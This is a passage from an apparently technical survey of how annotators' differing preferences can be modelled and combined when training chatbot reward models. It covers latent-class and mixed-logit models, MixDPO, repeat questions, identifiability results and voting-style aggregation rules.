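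As in the surveys, constraining some weights to zero would make the classes easier to interpret and leave fewer weights to estimate. With ten named attributes, three classes with unconstrained weights have 30 weights in total. If the classes share one set of weights and differ only in which weights are zero, there are ten to estimate, using all annotators' choices. This could matter a great deal when each annotator makes only a few choices.

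In the soft version of EM, the analyst makes one copy of each comparison per class and sets the difference in accuracy to zero in the copy for any class that ignores accuracy. Each copy counts in proportion to the annotator's probability of belonging to that class. A single logistic regression on all the copies then gives the shared weights.

The obstacle is that the developer needs a list of named attributes and a measure of each for every answer, because setting one of 2,880 unlabelled features to zero would mean nothing. The list that Movva and colleagues generated automatically does not include accuracy, and to measure it, someone would have to check the facts in both answers.

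The constraint can also be wrong. Personalities 1 and 2 in the test by Chidambaram and colleagues have opposite signs on three traits, so no single shared set of weights can represent both. People who care only a little about an attribute would also be a problem, since Hess and colleagues found that constrained models count many of them as ignoring it. A developer could check for both problems by fitting the classes without the constraint. If the unconstrained model is clearly better at predicting new choices by the same annotators, the constraint is removing differences that matter.

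## Mixed-logit reward models tested on PRISM and other data

The latent-class models in the previous section divide annotators into a few types. If people differ mostly by degree, as Hess and colleagues found among travellers, a mixed logit is more suitable because it lets weights vary continuously. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) applies a mixed logit to chatbot training, but only the scale varies in its model. Three other methods let the weights vary from person to person.

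### A random scale

Direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, takes as an answer's reward $r$ the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since this training began. It adjusts the chatbot to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. A fixed number, often 0.1, multiplies every difference in reward. Imai and colleagues call it the sensitivity, and it does the same job as the scale $\lambda$ in the logit formula:

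$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma(\lambda\,\Delta r),\qquad \Delta r=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

MixDPO treats $\lambda$ as a random draw and averages over it:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\big[\sigma(\lambda\,\Delta r)\big].$$

Training fits the distribution of $\lambda$ along with the chatbot. Imai and colleagues tried two distributions that allow only positive values. With the log-normal, the logarithm of $\lambda$ follows a normal curve, and the software averages over 16 draws at each step. With the gamma, which is also skewed, a formula gives the average directly. Training took about 2% longer with the log-normal and 10% longer with the gamma.

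### Win rates on three datasets

The researchers trained two small open models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training, using 425 test examples per dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers.

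| Dataset | Model | Fixed scale | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic | Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic | Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The paper's headline result is that the gamma version of MixDPO gained 11.2 points for Pythia on PRISM. The same version lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic's data. Imai and colleagues treat preferences in Anthropic's data as homogeneous, and write that MixDPO behaves like the ordinary fixed-scale method when preferences are homogeneous. If it did, the gamma version should have matched the fixed-scale chatbot on that data.

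The size of the main reported gain is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives different figures for the same settings. There, the fixed scale gets 58.7% and the gamma version 64.0%, a gain of 5.3 points. For Pythia on Anthropic's data, the log-normal version also does better than the fixed scale in the main results but worse in the appendix.

Some of the gain may be unrelated to differences between annotators. In one control, the researchers drew $\lambda$ from a preset log-normal distribution that training did not adjust. For Pythia on PRISM, this scored 63.5%, similar to the 61% to 65% that the learned versions scored depending on the learning rate. The researchers also tried only one fixed scale, 0.1. A different fixed value might have closed part of the gap, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the randomness.

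### Margins for subgroups

Imai and colleagues also measured the preference margin, because win rates don't show who benefits. The margin is the log-probability the chatbot gives to the answer an annotator preferred, minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected answer. PRISM records annotators' age, gender, education and employment, and whether a conversation was about values, a controversial topic or a topic of the user's choice.

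With a fixed scale, margins differed widely between education groups and tended to be lower in the smaller ones. An average over all comparisons obscures this difference because it mostly reflects the large groups. For Pythia on PRISM, neither version of MixDPO lowered the margin in any subgroup, and both raised the average margin, whether comparisons or subgroups were weighted equally. The paper plots these gains but doesn't list their sizes.

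Margins can widen for a subgroup without the chatbot serving it better. Averaging over a random $\lambda$ flattens the S-shaped curve, so the model needs a larger difference in reward to predict the same share of votes. With a fixed scale of 0.1, it takes a difference of 22 to predict that 90% of people choose an answer. With the initial gamma distribution, it takes about 29. Training with a random $\lambda$ on the same votes therefore tends to widen margins for everybody. The share of each subgroup's choices that the chatbot ranks correctly would be a better measure, because scaling up all rewards does not change it.

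### Why a random scale cannot represent ignored attributes

In the worked example, people who check accuracy prefer the correct but unformatted answer P, and people who ignore it prefer the tidy, wrong answer Q. MixDPO cannot represent both groups because every draw of $\lambda$ is positive, so if P has the higher reward, everyone is more likely to choose P. A draw close to zero describes someone who chooses almost at random, like the non-attending class in the coastal surveys. No draw describes someone who ignores accuracy but cares about formatting, or who ignores tone but cares about accuracy.

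Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They describe their model as one of people who agree on what quality consists of but respond to it more or less strongly. They cite McFadden and Train's (2000) theorem that a mixed logit with a separate random coefficient for every attribute can approximate any random utility model, a very broad class of models of choice. The theorem does not carry over to a model with a single random multiplier.

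MixDPO also draws a new $\lambda$ for each comparison instead of one for each annotator, so someone who answers 20 questions gets 20 unrelated scales. Unlike a mixed logit for panel data, it ignores which choices came from the same person, so in effect it replaces the logit curve with a flatter one.

This also weakens the paper's claim that the learned variance of $\lambda$ measures how much preferences vary in a dataset. Doubling every $\lambda$ and halving every reward quadruples the variance but leaves all predictions unchanged. The variance was generally lower on Anthropic's data than on the other two datasets, but in the runs the paper highlights, the mean of $\lambda$ was lower too, so the difference may only reflect the scale of $\lambda$.

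The label "homogeneous" is also doubtful for Anthropic's data. Imai and colleagues use the dataset as a control because it came from only about 115 annotators, covers few values and has no demographic labels. But annotators judged its two parts by conflicting criteria. This conflict may not appear as a wide spread in $\lambda$ because a flexible model can usually infer the criterion from the request.

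*Flexibility without foresight* (2025) argues that a mixed logit or latent-class model that fits past choices better may not predict new ones better. Such a model needs a person's past choices to tailor its predictions to that person. Without any, it can only average over the whole population.

### Inferring a user's tastes from two to eight answers

Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describes each user by a short list of hidden numbers, $z$. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's comparisons and estimates a normal distribution $q(z)$ for these numbers. The reward model then scores an answer from both the answer and $z$, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. Training maximises

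$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\sum_t\log\sigma\big(r(y^w_t,z)-r(y^l_t,z)\big)\Big]-c\,D\big(q(z)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term rewards good predictions of the user's choices. In the second, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated distribution and a standard normal, and $c$ sets the strength of this penalty. Each user has one $z$ for all their comparisons, as in a mixed logit for panel data. The weights need not follow a normal distribution even though $z$ does, because the reward model can turn $z$ into weights in any way it learns.

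To test the method, the researchers used GPT-4's ratings to simulate users who each judged answers by only one attribute. With two types of user, one judging helpfulness and the other honesty, a version built on the small model GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. The GPT-2 version needed two to eight answers from each user. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

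The pooled model scores low partly because of how the researchers built the test. They removed the pairs on which all users agreed or had no clear preference. With two types of users, the types disagreed on every remaining pair, so any single ranking satisfies one type and fails the other on each pair.

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the method can stop distinguishing between users. On data with four types of user, it predicted 57.0% of choices with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 57.1% for a pooled model. The encoder gave every user practically the same $z$. This happened with both Llama models they tried and at all three penalty strengths.

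The penalty is smallest when the encoder returns the standard normal distribution whatever the user chose. This failure occurs when the reward model can predict choices fairly well from the text of the answers alone. It then gains little from $z$, and training drifts towards a pooled reward model, which treats all users alike. A developer could mistakenly believe that the resulting chatbot adapts to its users.

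Kim and Kim's remedy pairs each user with an imaginary opposite who makes the reverse choice in every comparison. They train the encoder to give the user and the opposite opposing average values of $z$, which it can do only by using their choices. Together with two changes to how the model builds and uses $z$, this raised accuracy on the four types to 61.6%. On two types, accuracy rose only from 62.4% to 63.3%. All of these users were simulated, so the results do not show how often the failure occurs with real annotators.

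### Adding response times

The theory in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) assumes that each person scores answers by a weighted sum of known attributes, with weights that differ from person to person. Sun, Xu and Wei train a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict a person's next choice from several of their other choices. To adapt the network to someone new, the developer gives it that person's choices instead of retraining it.

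The theory covers a simplified transformer. It codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the differences between the options, averages over the person's comparisons and converts the result into weights by a fixed linear rule. If the options differ only by one unit of accuracy, the average is 0 for someone who ignores accuracy, 0.46 for someone with a weight of 1 and 0.91 for someone with a weight of 3. A linear rule that correctly converts 0.46 into 1 converts 0.91 into 1.96 instead of 3. The same flattening made decisive annotators count for less in the pooled model.

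Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to new people from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", but their proof covers only this fixed linear rule. Logistic regression on enough of a person's choices would recover the weights, because how often the person chooses each way reflects how strong the preference is.

Response times can help avoid the flattening. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Under this model, the average coded choice divided by the average response time is exactly proportional to the difference in scores. A linear rule can then recover large weights as well as small ones.

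Sun and colleagues tested the idea on 42 people who chose between gambles for different foods. After 16 choices, a GPT-2 model predicted the choices of a held-out group with 70.5% accuracy with response times and 63.1% without them. After four choices, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%. The attributes came from each participant's ratings of the foods, so the inputs already captured much of how people differed. An annotator's ratings of accuracy and tone would not normally be available, and the time spent on two chatbot answers also depends on their length.

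### Reweighting a set of scorers

The sparse reward experts in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) build on the mixture of reward models by Shen and colleagues. The main version has 20 reward models, called experts, and a small network, called the router, that weights them according to the prompt. Extra training terms push the router to rely on few experts per prompt but use all of them across prompts, and push the experts' scores to be uncorrelated. To adapt to a new preference, the developer freezes the experts and refits the router.

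In the main test, each new preference was a single attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour, and the test used pairs whose winner depends on that attribute. With 50 comparisons, accuracy over seven attributes rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%. The same design without the extra training terms gained 9.6 points. Five comparisons raised accuracy by about 14 points, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 comparisons.

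Accuracy rose by 43 points on linguistic creativity but by only 4.7 points, to 83.6%, on factual accuracy. An ordinary reward model with no adaptation scored higher on factual accuracy, at 85.9%, as did the design without the extra terms, at 89.2%. The average gain was 2.5 points for five simulated users who each combined several criteria.

As Wang and colleagues point out, the router's only input is the prompt. The experts therefore specialise in kinds of request, such as competition mathematics or summaries. A person who ignores accuracy does so for every kind of request, and the router has no accuracy expert to switch off. It can still combine experts to predict this person's choices, but the weights would not show which attribute the person ignores.

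### A spike at zero

When many people ignore an attribute, the distribution of its weight has a spike at zero. In the worked example, 70% of annotators have a weight of 0 on accuracy and 30% have a weight of 3. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation places only 5% of people between −0.1 and 0.1. It also gives 26% a negative weight, which would mean they prefer wrong answers, though no annotator in the example does. The average is still right, but the curve would mislead a developer who used it to describe minorities.

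A log-normal curve avoids negative weights but misses the spike in another way, as the British rail survey by Hess and colleagues shows. The table's shares for free Wi-Fi come from the estimates of two models, one with a log-normal curve alone and one with a zero class added.

| Weight on free Wi-Fi | Log-normal alone | Zero class and log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0% | 80% |
| Between 0 and 0.1 | 36% | less than 1% |
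| 0.1 to 1 | 50% | 6% |
| Above 1 | 14% | 15% |

The two models give similar estimates of how many commuters care a lot about Wi-Fi, but different estimates for the rest. The log-normal curve has to fall smoothly from the keen minority towards zero, so it implies that half of all commuters have a modest interest in Wi-Fi, compared with only 6% in the other model.

Collins studied the problem with simulated respondents in a 2012 thesis, *Attribute nonattendance in discrete choice models*. Mixed logits without a zero class handled ignored attributes poorly, and the size of the errors depended on how many respondents ignored an attribute and how much the other respondents differed.

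A spike-and-continuous mixture combines the latent-class model with the mixed logit:

$$L_n=\sum_q\pi_q\int\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T_n}P(y_{nt}\mid\beta\circ\delta_q)\Big]f(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

The list $\delta_q$ sets the ignored weights to zero, as before, and $f$ now describes only how weights vary among people who consider an attribute.

Hess and colleagues used this model for the zero classes in their three surveys. *A model for the simultaneous inference of attribute nonattendance and taste heterogeneity* (2013) reports that a similar model fitted choices between short flights better than a mixed logit alone. It also warns of identification problems.

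Adding zero classes does not always change the conclusions. In the survey of rail and bus commuters, Hess and colleagues found no one who ignored the fare or travel time, and the average value of an hour saved was £6.00 without zero classes and £6.09 with them. In the survey of rail commuters, 16% ignored the fare, and adding zero classes lowered the average from £22.94 to £13.23. The lower figure excludes the people who ignored the fare, because no finite value exists for them.

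None of the reward models above has a zero class. Variational preference learning could in principle approximate one, since its reward model can map a wide range of $z$ to a weight near zero. Its tests measured only how well it predicted choices, so they do not show whether it correctly estimates how many people ignore an attribute. Vij and Krueger's grid can find a group with zero weight without a zero class, but it needed named attributes and thousands of classes.

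## Repeat questions and abstentions: the data needed to find subgroups

Even a well-designed model cannot find subgroups if the data would look the same without them. Developers can change the data they collect, for example by asking some annotators the same question twice or by letting annotators decline to choose.

### Three populations behind a tied vote

Suppose 1,000 people each compare the same two answers once, and the vote splits evenly. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota describe three populations that would produce this tie. Everyone may be unsure, leaning toward one answer today and just as easily toward the other tomorrow. Half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Or nobody may have a preference, and people pick at random because the form requires a choice.

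A developer should treat these cases differently. If annotators are unsure, averaging more votes reduces the noise. If they split into groups with firm, opposing preferences, each group may need its own reward model. If no annotator has a preference, the comparison contains nothing to learn.

To see why single votes cannot separate them, code a choice of one answer as +1, a choice of the other as −1, and no preference as 0. Let $m$ be a person's average response if they could answer the same question many times. Three quantities describe the population: the mean of $m$, written $\mu$; the variance of $m$ between people, written $\tau$, which measures lasting disagreement; and the share of responses that express no preference, $\alpha$. If people without a preference choose by a fair coin toss, a random vote goes to the first answer with probability

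$$P(+1)=\frac{1+\mu}{2}.$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula, so more votes only make the estimate of $\mu$ more precise. The vote share does limit $\alpha$ to at most $1-|\mu|$ and $\tau$ to at most $1-\alpha-\mu^2$, but these limits are wide. After a 60–40 vote, for example, the share of responses that expressed no preference could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

### Asking the same annotator again

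Suppose each person answers the question twice, and the two answers, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, are independent given who the person is. For someone with average response $m$, the expected product of the answers is $m^2$. Averaging over people gives $\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2]=\mathbb{E}[m^2]$, and subtracting $\mu^2$ leaves the variance of $m$:

$$\tau=\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2]-\mu^2=\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2).$$

Lasting disagreement is therefore the covariance of repeated answers. It also follows from two disagreement rates. The product of two answers is −1 when they differ and +1 when they match, so the chance that they differ is one half of 1 minus the expected product. For two different people the expected product is $\mu^2$, which gives

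$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2}-\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[m^2]}{2}=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Lasting disagreement is thus twice the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers.

| Population behind the tie | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | $\tau$ | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone unsure | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
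| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

In the worked example, the correct but unformatted answer P nearly tied overall with the tidy but wrong answer Q. P won 31% of choices among annotators who ignore accuracy and 90% among those who check it. Two random annotators disagree about this pair 50% of the time, while a single annotator asked twice gives different answers 35% of the time. The difference between these rates implies that about 29% of the disagreement comes from annotators wanting different things.

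Estimating $\tau$ for a single comparison takes hundreds of repeats, so most developers would do better to average over many comparisons. If two people vote on each of 1,000 comparisons and one of them answers twice, the standard error of the average gap is about two percentage points. Estimating $\mu$ from a few votes and squaring it is simpler, but it understates $\tau$. With four votes on an evenly split pair, the error is 0.25 on average.

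The method assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, but they may not be. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make an unsure population look like two groups with opposing preferences. Someone with no preference may also always choose the answer on the left, which looks like a firm opinion unless the developer swaps the positions at random.

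The timing of the repeat matters too. In the hypothetical company from an earlier section, every annotator judges helpfulness in the morning and harm in the afternoon. If these annotators answer a question and its repeat on the same morning, they appear to belong to lasting subgroups, but the apparent subgroups disappear if the repeats come at random times of day.

Even lasting disagreement need not be about values. As Saravanan and colleagues point out, annotators may consistently differ in how they read the instructions.

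### Letting annotators decline

Repeat questions cannot separate annotators who are unsure from those who have no preference, because both answer inconsistently. Letting annotators decline to answer does separate them, since the share who decline directly estimates $\alpha$. But abstentions alone cannot separate unsure annotators from camps with firm preferences, so a developer needs both kinds of data to tell all three populations apart.

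Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 512 single votes per comparison, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with the option to decline. A rule based on single votes chose among the three remedies about as well as chance. With repeats added, the rule detected lasting disagreement but missed the lack of preference. With only the option to decline added, it detected the lack of preference but missed lasting disagreement. With both, it reliably chose the right remedy. But the simulated annotators followed the assumptions of the proofs exactly, so the simulations check the mathematics and do not show how people would respond to repeated questions.

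People may decline to choose because they find the answers equally good, can't judge them, object to both, or want to finish sooner. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't tell" would help identify the first two reasons. Developers would also need to change their training method to use these responses. *TODO* (2024) notes that the standard objective of direct preference optimization cannot handle ties.

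### Linking different answers from one person

A developer may not need to repeat questions if the data show which answers came from the same person. But developers typically do not retain annotator identifiers, according to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026).

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. They also prove that the usual kinds of estimator, including maximum likelihood, cannot consistently estimate how much people's scores vary. To estimate this variance, it is enough to have pairs of comparisons by the same person, which can be about different prompts. The researchers train a model to predict the chance that one person makes two given choices, then apply it to the same comparison twice. If $p$ is a person's probability of choosing one answer, this gives the average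 of $p^2$ and hence the variance of $p$, which equals $\tau/4$. The variance of the difference in scores, $\Delta r$, is then approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta r)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\sigma'(\overline{\Delta r})^2},$$

where $\overline{\Delta r}$ is the average difference and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logit curve.

For P and Q, the formula gives about 1.2, below the true variance of 1.9, because the logit curve flattens large differences. An approximate correction can still help. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary direct preference optimization favoured a compromise between the types. With the correction, it favoured the answers with the highest average utility.

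With much richer data, the developer can recover the average without this approximation. Suppose the developer knows the groups, the groups are equally large, and one member of each group judges every comparison. If members choose independently by the logit formula, the chance that all prefer P divided by the chance that all prefer Q is the product of their individual odds of preferring P. The logarithm of this product is the sum of their score differences, so the developer can tell which answer has the higher average utility by comparing how often panels unanimously choose each one.

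Unanimous panels can be extremely rare, though. A panel of ten that matches the worked example, with seven members who ignore accuracy and three who check it, agrees on P or Q about once in 3,600 comparisons. When it does agree, it chooses P 2.7 times as often as Q. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any direct training objective that recovers the average must discard the panels that disagree. They suggest fitting a reward model to each group and averaging the scores instead.

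### Assuming that there are only two groups

Latent-class models are meant to make up for missing links by assuming that the population consists of a few groups. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze", and two theorems about them seem to conflict.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) studies an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings and proves that even unlimited pairwise comparisons do not always identify a mixture of two classes. In the paper's counterexample, each class is indifferent between all the options except one. This could happen if one answer is correct and the others all contain the same error but are otherwise equally good. The only useful information in the comparisons is then how often the correct answer wins.

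In the worked example, 70% of annotators ignore accuracy and the others give it a weight of 3. If two answers differ only in accuracy, by one unit, the correct one wins 64% of votes. It would also win 64% if half the annotators ignored accuracy and the others gave it a weight of 1.22, so one vote per person cannot show whether 70% or 50% ignore it. Asking each person twice would distinguish the two populations, because people would change their vote in 38% of cases in the first and 43% in the second.

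By contrast, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that single pairwise comparisons "generically" identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models when there are at least five options. "Generically" means that the exceptions have zero volume among all possible mixtures, so a mixture drawn at random is almost surely identifiable. Four options are too few because they give only six pairs to observe, while the mixture has seven unknowns (three free scores for each class and one number for the class shares). Five options give ten pairs and nine unknowns. Having enough pairs does not guarantee a unique solution, so the researchers used algebraic geometry and computer algebra to prove that the solution is generically unique.

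Both theorems hold without contradiction because Zhao and Xia's counterexample needs exact ties, which are an exception of this kind. But exact ties are plausible when people ignore attributes. Someone who ignores accuracy, for example, is exactly indifferent between answers that differ only in accuracy. A developer who studies non-attendance should therefore not assume that the exceptions are rare.

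The positive result is also compatible with the impossibility theorem of Shirali and colleagues, which rules out a method that works for every population. Zhang and colleagues allow exceptions and assume exactly two classes. They also assume that the developer knows the exact vote share for every pair, which would take very many votes on the same few answers, while most chatbot comparisons get only a few votes each.

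### When two comparisons per annotator are enough

Ge and colleagues obtain stronger results by assuming that everyone scores answers with a weighted sum of known attributes. In their main model, people always choose the answer with the higher score, and the developer can ask about any combination of attribute differences.

One comparison per person is then enough to find the average weights. Each comparison gives an arrow in the space of attributes, pointing from the rejected answer to the chosen one. If the questions cover all directions equally, the parts of a person's arrows perpendicular to their weights cancel on average, so their average arrow points along their weights. The average over the population points along the average weights.

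This is consistent with the finding that anonymous data cannot reveal average utility, because the model also assumes that everyone's weight vector has the same length, which means that nobody cares more than anyone else overall. If the annotators in the worked example always chose the answer with the higher score, the method would estimate the average ratio of accuracy to formatting at 0.36, the figure calculated earlier for weight vectors of equal length, instead of 0.90.

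One comparison per person does not show how much people differ. Suppose half of one population likes long answers and half likes short ones, while half of another likes a formal tone and half a casual one. Every question splits the vote evenly in both. Two comparisons per person distinguish the populations, because each person in the first consistently favours either long or short answers.

Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights. One comparison per person identifies the averages of odd powers of the weights, such as the mean and the mean cube. Even powers, such as squares, are products of odd ones, so their averages can be found from pairs of answers by the same person. Ge and colleagues show that one graded answer per person is also enough if people report whether their preference exceeds a threshold, and that almost any threshold works. This requires the threshold,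 such as "strongly prefer", to mean the same thing to everyone.

An earlier section found that it takes at least three questions per annotator to separate people who care a little about accuracy from people who care a lot. Every question in that example had the same one-unit difference in accuracy, so two answers per annotator gave only two independent numbers for three unknowns (two weights and a class share). Questions that vary in direction give many more numbers. The theorem of Ge and colleagues also assumes that no group of people shares exactly the same weight or has a weight of zero, as people who ignore an attribute do, although they say the results can be extended to such cases.

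Two answers per person identify the distribution of weights only if there are enough people. They do not determine any one annotator's weights, so a developer who wants to assign people to groups needs many more answers from each person.

### Why a third answer helps

Someone who picks A from three answers has preferred it to both B and C, so a single choice provides two linked comparisons from the same person. This helps explain why the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues identified simulated personalities better with three phrases than with two. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in a linear model with Bradley–Terry choices, one pairwise comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this limitation as the motivation for feedback on three options.

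Suppose people compare a short, a medium and a long answer. For half of them, each step up in length adds 2 points to an answer's value, and for the other half it subtracts 2 points. In pairs, each answer gets half the votes, as it would if everyone were indifferent. When people choose the best of all three, the medium answer gets only 12% of the votes, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

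Longer rankings contain even more linked comparisons. Zhao and Xia prove that rankings of four options always identify a two-class mixture, and that choices from sets of two, three and four options together do too.

Some public datasets already let researchers link answers from the same person. Community Alignment records who cast each vote, PRISM records which user had each conversation, and the Reddit summary dataset described earlier records which worker made each comparison. Researchers can use these links to fit latent-class models and mixed logits, but they still need to repeat questions deliberately to measure how consistently people answer them.

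### A questionnaire that tests for a zero weight

To find out whether an annotator ignores accuracy, a developer can write pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy and give the annotator several of them. Other pairs should differ only in formatting, to check whether the annotator is paying attention. The table shows how four annotators would respond. The first three have a weight of 1 on formatting, and the fourth, who is careless, chooses at random.

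| Difference between the answers | Chosen answer | Ignores accuracy | Cares a little (weight 0.4) | Checks accuracy (weight 3) | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by one unit | Accurate | 50% | 60% | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy, by five units | Accurate | 50% | 88% | 100% | 50% |
| Formatting, by two units | Tidy | 88% | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| One is more accurate by five units, the other tidier by 0.8 | Accurate | 31% | 77% | 100% | 50% |

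The pairs need to include serious errors. An annotator who cares a little about accuracy has a 17% chance of picking the accurate answer in at least eight of ten pairs with a one-unit difference, compared with 5% for someone who ignores accuracy. With five-unit differences, the chances are 89% and 5%. The formatting pairs then separate someone who ignores only accuracy from someone who is careless about everything. Ten pairs of each kind are enough to roughly judge one annotator, though an even smaller weight on accuracy would still be hard to tell from zero.

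Pairs that differ in only one attribute may draw attention to it, so an annotator who overlooks errors in ordinary comparisons may notice a wrong date when the texts are otherwise identical. To guard against this, the tidier answer in the last row is also the inaccurate one. The developer can compare these choices with those between a plain and a tidy answer that are equally accurate. If the annotator gives accuracy no weight, they should choose the plain answer 31% of the time in both cases.

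Spreading the questions over several days helps to identify annotators whose attention changes, since they would do better at some times than at others.

The developer cannot tell from these questions why a weight is zero. An annotator who does not care about accuracy, cannot judge it, or does not want to make the effort to check it will choose the accurate answer half the time, no matter how large the error is or how often the developer repeats the question.

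The developer could mark the error, explain it and ask again. Annotators who now choose the accurate answer may have valued accuracy all along, or they may have inferred from the marking which answer the developer wants. If annotators still choose at random, lack of knowledge and the effort of checking no longer explain their choices, so indifference to accuracy becomes the more likely reason.

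## Combining subgroups: the average, the majority and the worst-off group

After finding subgroups and estimating their weights, a developer still has to combine the subgroups into the single score used to train the chatbot. Political scientists have debated a similar step in election surveys, where an average over voters can come out in favour of something most of them oppose.

### A candidate attribute that most voters oppose

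In these surveys, respondents choose between invented candidates who differ in attributes such as gender, age and policy. Researchers usually report an attribute's average marginal component effect, which is the average change in a candidate's chance of getting a respondent's vote when that attribute changes, while the candidate's other attributes and the opponent vary at random. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) showed that this effect can be positive even if most voters prefer a candidate without the attribute. They concluded that the effect has little bearing on the questions political scientists care about.

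Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, defended using the average. One of their examples illustrates both positions. It has three types of voter and eight possible candidates, who each have or lack attributes A, B and C. The table gives each voter type's chance of voting for a candidate with or without A against a random opponent, calculated from the rankings in the example.

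| Type of voter | Share | Candidate with A | Candidate without A | Effect of A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly wants A | 30% | 75% | 25% | +50 |
| Mildly opposes A, strongly wants C | 40% | 44% | 56% | −12.5 |
| Mildly opposes A, strongly opposes C | 30% | 44% | 56% | −12.5 |
| All voters | 100% | 53% | 47% | +6.25 |

If two candidates differ only in A, the one without it wins 70% to 30%. Yet having A raises a candidate's average vote share by about six points, because A affects the first type's votes four times as much as anyone else's.

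Bansak and colleagues accept this result, but reply that real candidates almost never differ in a single attribute. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal. But that preference decides hardly any votes, so the average effect of handedness would rightly be close to zero. Their own example also supports this reply, because under majority rule a candidate with A beats a candidate without it in 10 of the 16 possible pairings, although most voters oppose A. The other two types of voter disagree about C, so one of them often sides with the voters who want A.

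They also reviewed 82 recent articles on voting and found that 87% studied vote shares or the individual votes behind them, which the average effect measures. The share of voters who prefer an attribute is a different quantity, and they argue that a typical survey has too few answers per respondent to estimate it.

The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which quantity matters. "Intensity" also has a narrow meaning in the defence. The average effect is a version of the Borda count, which is computed only from rankings, so the first type's preference for A is intense only in the sense that these voters rank A above both B and C. The average effect is therefore a good summary of votes, but it does not measure how much voters gain or lose.

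The earlier paper called estimating this share infeasible, but Hainmueller has since helped to do it. In *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) trained a neural network to predict respondents' weights from characteristics such as party, age and education. They applied it to a survey of 1,191 people who had each made three choices between candidates. The average weight on gender was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the network predicted that 83% of respondents preferred women. Gender accounted for only about 3% of the variation in respondents' scores for candidates, compared with 66% for the policy agenda. Empathy also had an average weight near zero, but this was because respondents were almost evenly split, with 49% favouring empathetic candidates and 51% opposing them.

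The 83% figure is less certain than it looks. The network predicts the same weight for two respondents with the same characteristics, even if only one of them cares about gender. Many of the weights are close to zero, so a small error can reverse their sign. The network also almost never predicts a weight of exactly zero, so it counts respondents who ignored gender as preferring either women or men.

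### The same two answers under three rules

In the worked example, 70% of people have weights (0, 1) on accuracy and formatting, and 30% have (3, 1). Answer P scores (1, 0) because it is correct but unformatted, and answer Q scores (0, 0.8) because it is wrong but tidy.

P has the higher average utility (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.90, against 0.80 for Q). Q comes first by majority, because 70% of people score it higher. Q also comes first if the aim is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, because the people who ignore accuracy get 0 under P, whereas everyone gets at least 0.8 under Q.

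Suppose instead that the 70% value accuracy as much as the others do but failed to check it. Replacing their zeros with 3 gives P a score of 3 from everyone, against 0.8 for Q, so P wins under every rule.

All of these results except the majority count assume that utilities can be compared between people, which cannot be confirmed from their choices. The populations in the first three rows of the table make exactly the same choices.

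| Population | Average utility | Majority | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
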